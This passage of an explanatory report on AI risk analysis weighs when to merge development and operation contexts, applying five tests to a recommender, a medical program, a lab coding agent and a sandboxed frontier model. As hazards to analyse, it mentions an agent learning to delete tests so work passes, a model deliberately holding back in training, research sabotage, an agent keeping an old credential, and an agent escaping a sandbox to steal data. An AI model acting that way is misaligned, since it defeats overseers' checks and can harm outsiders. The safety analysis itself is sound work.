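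When an error is irreparable, a falling error rate may not be reassuring. Suppose retraining reduces the chance of such an error from 1% on the agent's first task to $1\%/\sqrt{t}$ on task $t$. After a year of 50,000 tasks, the chance per task is only 0.0045%, but the bank had only about a 1% chance of getting through the year without a disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of adding up losses, as the standard model does. They prove that, in general, a learner that doesn't keep asking the mentor for help is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. A learner can do better when the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn.

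The mentor does the job of a careful operator and knows things the learning system does not. This remedy for irreversible errors therefore brings back part of the separation between development and operation that merging removes.

Retraining can also fail when every individual decision is low-stakes. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand. Retraining corrects only what the objective counts as a mistake. If the bank's programmers keep accepting changes that delete tests, faster retraining would spread that behavior sooner.

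### Five tests for a full merge

The arguments and 2026 incidents described above suggest five conditions for merging actors, stages and evidence all at once. These conditions are a synthesis and have no official standing.

- The same party decides on training and on use.
- The version that learns is the version that acts.
- The system has the same reach in training, testing and use.
- The same people are exposed in all three.
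- People can notice mistakes and undo them before they compound.

For the first condition, the analyst should check whether the people who see a live failure can get the system retrained, and whether the people who train it can suspend its use. Belonging to the same company is not enough, and two departments that rarely speak to each other are better treated as separate actors.

If the version that learns is not the one that acts, test results and complaints may concern different systems. A company can have a good reason not to meet this condition for merging the two contexts. It may deliberately separate the stages to protect its users, letting a working copy learn while a tested copy stays in service.

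To compare reach, an analyst needs a description of each setting. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, recommends adapting the operational design domain, an idea from self-driving cars that describes the conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have so many possible applications that nobody can properly evaluate their risks without such a description. For the bank's agent, it would list the agent's tools, credentials and data, and whether a person approves its changes. One additional credential could be enough to fail the test.

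Two settings can have the same reach and still expose different people. Suppose a company tests a financial advice agent on 500 of its own employees, then offers it to pensioners. The agent can send the same messages in both settings, but an employee may recover from a €1,000 loss more easily than a pensioner.

The last condition is a practical version of the low-stakes assumption. The delay $k$ should include both the time between updates and the time people take to notice a mistake. An agent might retrain every five hours, but if customers take three weeks to complain about a double charge, the agent will do about 2,900 more tasks at the bank before anyone can correct it. This condition is the most important of the five because, if it isn't met, good average performance may never make up for one bad decision.

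### Applying the tests

The table applies the tests to four systems. For the sandboxed test, the analyst decides whether to treat everything as development and omit operational hazards.

| Test | Recommender trained on live clicks | Medical device with fixed weights | Laboratory's internal coding agent | Frontier model in a sandboxed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same party decides | Yes | No | Yes, if the teams share authority | Yes, unless a vendor runs the test |
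| Learning version acts | Nearly | No, nothing learns in use | Usually not | In training runs, but not in evaluations |
| Same reach | Yes | Only if the equipment and procedures match | No | Only while the boundary holds |
| Same people exposed | Mostly | No | No | Only while the boundary holds |
| Mistakes noticed and undone | Yes for a poor suggestion, no for slow harm | Often not | Yes for many bad edits, no for a fault in the next model | Not after a break-in |
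| Reasonable choice | Full merge for routine errors | Pool some accuracy data | One list of actors, two sets of hazards | One list of actors, two sets of hazards |

The recommender comes closest to passing. *TAGR* (2026) describes a system that chooses live-stream advertisements for the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and serves more than 400 million users a day. The system trains continually on users' responses, and the platform periodically copies the updated weights to the servers that choose the advertisements. Someone who sees an irrelevant advertisement loses a few seconds, and the next update can take the response into account. One analysis with one error rate is enough for mistakes like this.

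A merged analysis is not enough for slower kinds of harm. Behdin and colleagues note that a recommender changes its users' preferences by repeatedly suggesting certain content. If months of shopping advertisements lead someone to spend more than they can afford, the system's data may show only that its suggestions are working. In Kuaishou's system, the model that estimates the value of each suggestion is trained on the same data stream, so it can't provide an independent check. An analyst should list this hazard separately and look for evidence in other sources, such as user surveys or complaints about debt.

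For the tumour-finding program, the analyst can sometimes pool data on accuracy. Suppose the program missed 40 of 1,000 tumours in the manufacturer's test and 5 of 100 in the hospital's first year. These rates, 4% and 5%, are compatible, and pooling them gives about 4.1%. If the hospital then buys a new scanner and the program misses 15 of the next 100 tumours, the pooled rate rises only to 5%, although the hospital's own rate has tripled to 15%. The hospital should therefore keep its own running figure even when pooling seems justified. Tests on stored scans also can't measure how a busy doctor will react when the program wrongly reports that a patient is healthy, and the harm from delayed treatment may be irreversible.

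The laboratory's internal coding agent looks like a better candidate for a full merge because one company controls everything. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would show that a similar situation is low-stakes. Its hypothetical example is an AI research agent inside the company that built it, which keeps training while it works. The agent runs in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Copies of the model debate whether the paper is true before anyone uses it.

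The argument depends on how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and 1% of them are bad, it takes about 10 bad actions, too few for sabotage that requires 50. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each error could be the worst one available. Even so, they say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques, partly because nobody yet knows how to rule out a model deliberately holding back during training.

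The laboratory's coding agent has far fewer restrictions. It edits live code, its session does not end with a reset, and one bad action may be enough to cause serious harm if it disables the filter on the next model's training data. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that two of their four main claims fail in high-stakes settings: that continued training will keep the error rate low, and that a low error rate is good enough. The laboratory could use one list of actors for both contexts, but it should analyse the agent's live work separately from its tests.

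A sandboxed test of a frontier model needs an operational analysis, even though nobody is using the model for real work. The break-ins of 2026 at Hugging Face and other companies happened during tests of this kind, and restarting a test can't undo the copying of someone's private code. The analysis therefore needs to cover the hazards that would arise if the sandbox boundary failed, including which outsiders could be harmed and how they would contact the laboratory.

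### Partial merging

A single analysis is cheaper to produce and easier for managers to read than two separate ones. It also reduces the chance that two teams each leave a hazard for the other to handle, which can easily happen with poisoned training data. A small company with a low-stakes product may be right to choose a single analysis.

The main disadvantage of merging the two contexts is that it can hide contradictions. Suppose the laboratory used its own agent to maintain a payment system. Its researchers tolerate the deleted tests because they believe a person reads every change, but another team has exempted small changes from review. A merged analysis might attribute both the belief and the exemption to "the company". Leveson's separate control structures would prompt the analyst to check whether that team had told the researchers.

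In a partial merge, the analyst lists each person or organisation once, with all its roles and powers, but considers separately what could go wrong in development and in operation. For the laboratory's internal agent, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Actor | Hazard in development | Hazard in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | They reward the agent for passing tests, and it learns to delete them | They rely on the agent's code without reading it |
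| Security staff | They dismiss an alert from a sandbox | They fail to notice that the agent has kept an old credential |
| Cloud company | It leaves a test machine connected to the internet | An outage delays an order to stop the agent |
| People outside the laboratory | An escaped agent steals their data | A faulty change exposes their data |

The analyst keeps evidence under the setting it came from and adds a link wherever a hazard in one column could cause a hazard in the other. For instance, if the agent learns to delete tests, it becomes more dangerous to rely on its code without reading it.

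*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement for evaluators inside an AI company. They could examine training runs for signs that training encourages harmful behaviour, and separately monitor models in use, since some problems may appear only in situations that training did not include. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also supports keeping two sets of hazards. It finds that safety measures during training can reduce unsafe behaviour but cannot anticipate all deployment conditions, and that controls during operation are especially important for agents because their actions can be irreversible.

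The extra work is worthwhile when the losses it can be expected to prevent exceed its cost. Suppose analyzing a second set of hazards costs $10,000 in staff time. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis will prevent a $5 million loss, its expected benefit is $50,000, and the laboratory should pay for it. The same analysis would be a waste of money for a music recommender whose routine errors could never cost more than a few thousand dollars in total.

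An analyst who merges the contexts should write down the answers to the five tests and review them whenever the system's tools, users or permissions change. Suppose the music service lets its recommender buy concert tickets for users who have saved their card details. Even if the weights stay the same, a wrong guess that used to lead a user to skip a song might now cost them €200 for a non-refundable ticket.
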